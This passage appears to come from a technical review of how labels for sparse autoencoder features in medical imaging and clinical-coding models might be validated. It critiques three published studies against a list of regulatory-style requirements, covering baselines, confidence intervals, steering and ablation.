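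An expert reference standard can't replace ablation as a test of causal use, and it can't be used at all when there is no concept to annotate. Suppose a feature responds to a faint lung texture that radiologists can see but have never named. It fires on 300 of 10,000 patients, and 30 of those 300 (10%) develop heart failure within a year, compared with 291 of the other 9,700 (3%). If the result held in new patients, the feature could be used as a predictor, just as doctors use some blood tests on similar evidence without fully understanding why they work.

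The feature would still need checks against simpler explanations. Hospitals tend to use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the texture might come from those machines. Comparing patients X-rayed on the same kind of machine would help rule this out. But success would validate only a prediction. Calling the feature "early heart failure" would add a claim about what the texture is that the prediction alone can't support.

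Clinical benefit is the one requirement that doesn't belong in a general test of labels. Developers of medical tools must show it because treatment carries risks and costs. But a researcher who uses a feature to find a fault in a model may help future patients a great deal even if the feature never improves a diagnosis. A developer who claims that showing the label to doctors improves care must still meet the requirement in full.

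Revalidation deserves more attention than it gets in SAE research. If a developer updates the X-ray model but not the SAE, feature 2117 receives different activations and may fire on different images. If the developer retrains the SAE, the new one may have no feature that corresponds to 2117. A change plan of the kind the FDA accepts could specify in advance a test set and a limit on how far sensitivity may fall. Suppose the feature detects 160 of 200 effusions before an update and 150 afterwards, missing 18 it used to detect and detecting 8 it used to miss. Sensitivity has fallen by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 9.9. The label would narrowly pass if the preset limit were 10 points, but would fail if it were 5.

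The nine requirements leave out two tests needed to support a claim about the model. One is intervention, which tests whether the model causally uses the concept. The other is comparison with a random baseline. Regulators have little reason to request this comparison because a diagnostic tool's correct answers clearly show that it has learned something, whereas a convincing label is weaker evidence of learning.

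### Three medical studies against the list

No published SAE study has set out to meet these requirements, so it would be unfair to fault the studies for falling short. Comparing three of them with the requirements still shows how far their results could support a claim about a label.

| | MAIRA-2 | CT and MRI images | Medical coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the features | language model | vision-language model | two medical experts and a language model |
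| Features judged | nearly all | 100 selected for each of two models | samples of 100 by the experts |
| Data for judging labels | SAE's training data | the images used to write the labels | the features' own strongest words |
| Random baseline | none | yes, but not for labels | yes |
| Confidence intervals | none | none | none |

None of the three appears to measure repeatability on the same patient, error rates by patient group, or the effect of a label on a clinician's decision.

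Bouzid and colleagues deserve credit for scoring 99.5% of their features, since many studies report only a selection. Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75. They wrote each label from 50 examples and scored it on up to 200 others, which is good practice, but all the examples came from the SAE's training data, which was also part of MAIRA-2's training set. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the labels would fit X-rays from another hospital.

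The firing examples came from the top fifth of each feature's range, so the scores also leave out weak firings. The negative examples were ones where the feature did not fire, in equal numbers where possible, which again hides misses. For example, the effusion feature would get its F1 of 0.84 if the judge said yes to 90 of 100 firing examples and 24 of 100 silent ones. If the feature fires on 1% of all tokens, the same rates applied to 10,000 tokens would match the label to 90 of the 100 firing tokens and 2,376 of the 9,900 silent ones. If the judge were right each time, the feature would fire on 90 of the 2,466 tokens that match its label, a sensitivity of about 4%.

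These counts are invented to fit the score, and the true sensitivity may be much higher. A feature could fire on one word of a report but not the next, which would count as a miss here but not in a test of whole reports. Still, Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision and concluded that their labels tend to be too general. A test on randomly drawn X-rays with radiologists' annotations would show how many effusions the feature misses.

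Their steering experiment goes further than most medical work on causal effects because it covered 7,906 X-ray studies and counted unintended changes. For every feature, at most 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. About 35% of attempts changed nothing. Among features with an F1 above 0.85, those that fired more often tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.40. If this holds more widely, labels for rare findings will be the hardest to support with steering.

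*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* does best on independent data. The researchers held out all scans from three of their ten institutions to test image retrieval. The label test was less strict because the judge, which compared each true label with four wrong ones, saw the same images used to write the label. It ranked the true label first for 83 of 100 features in DINOv3 (95% interval about 74% to 89%) and 70 of 100 in BiomedParse, a model trained on medical images (about 60% to 78%). Guessing would give 20 of 100.

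The researchers picked the 100 features with the highest coherence scores in each model, so neither figure applies to the whole dictionary. The wrong labels came from randomly chosen features, so many were probably as easy to rule out as random passages that don't activate the feature in a detection test.

They also trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. A classifier using features from these SAEs reached an AUC of 0.606 to 0.651 on anatomical tasks, far below the 0.907 reached with the trained model's full activations, even though some of the SAEs reconstructed the random model's activations well. Coherence scores separated the two models less cleanly, ranging from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random model and from 0.036 to 0.394 for the trained one, depending on the SAE's settings. The label test left out the random model, so nobody knows how many of its features would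 also have passed. The images show only normal anatomy, so the study can't support a disease label like "pleural effusion". The researchers name expert evaluation as a key next step.

In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a language model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes. Such models often highlight words that seem irrelevant, such as "and" as evidence for an infected surgical wound. SAE features could show what information the model had stored at that word, which in this case was about wounds that fail to heal.

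A licensed physician and a medical scientist in training tried to tell one random word apart from the four words, in context, on which a feature fired most strongly. They succeeded for 49% of features from one autoencoder, 56% from another and 44% from a random encoder. Guessing would give 20%. If each figure comes from 100 independent items, the better autoencoder's lead over the random encoder is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 26. The experts were also collaborators of the researchers. The autoencoders' lead was also modest when a medical language model judged far more features, with 46% and 44% for the autoencoders and 39% for the random encoder.

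The tests of causal use gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues ablated features at the highlighted words and divided the drop in the most likely code's probability by the total change in all other codes, so a higher ratio means a more specific effect. The autoencoders scored 0.326 and 0.319, and deleting the whole word scored 0.316, so ablating the features was hardly more specific than deleting the words they were meant to explain. When they instead forced single features to a very high value, one autoencoder could switch on 3,681 codes, exactly as many as the random encoder.

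The most impressive figure is that the autoencoders' features revealed the right code for 91% of the seemingly irrelevant words, compared with 37% for the random encoder. A word counted as explained if its code was among the ten codes most affected by any of the word's highly active features. The autoencoders had about eight times as many features as the random encoder, which may have given them more chances to include the right code. Comparing them with a random encoder of the same size, on notes not used to link features to codes, would show how much of the lead remains.
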